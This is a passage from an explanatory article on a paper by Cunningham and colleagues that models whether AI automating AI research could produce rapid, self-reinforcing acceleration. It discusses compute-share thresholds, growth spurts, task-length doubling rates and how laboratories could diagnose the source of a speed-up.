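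Another of their formulas shows how hard it is to reach the threshold by adding copies. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a measure of how much an extra point of capability is worth compared with more copies. Older studies put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would not be enough. No laboratory publishes the share it spends on running AI, though OpenAI wrote in July that the portion of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

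Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, because AI will improve some algorithms much more easily than others. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency roughly doubles, then stops rising until the other improves. Improvements that can be made separately and scored clearly, such as faster code, are most likely to come early and produce such a spurt. Two of the paper's co-authors, writing for METR, list several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

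The models also seem to be improving faster. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks that AI models can reliably complete by themselves now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven before. That is 1.75 times as fast, well below even the maximum of 5.7 in the table for *ρ* = −0.4, so we can't tell from it whether progress has such a limit. The comparison is also rough, because the table assumes a fixed number of chips while the actual supply was growing, and task length is a different measure from algorithmic efficiency.

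The speed-up also doesn't show which structure produced it. If it came from many separate improvements, it should fade as agents use up the easy ones, unless better coordination helps them find others. If it came from a chain of ideas that each depended on the last, it could continue as long as models keep getting better and faster at reasoning. If it came mainly from more experiments, it should follow the supply of chips. Laboratories could narrow this down by publishing when they found each improvement and which earlier ones it depended on.
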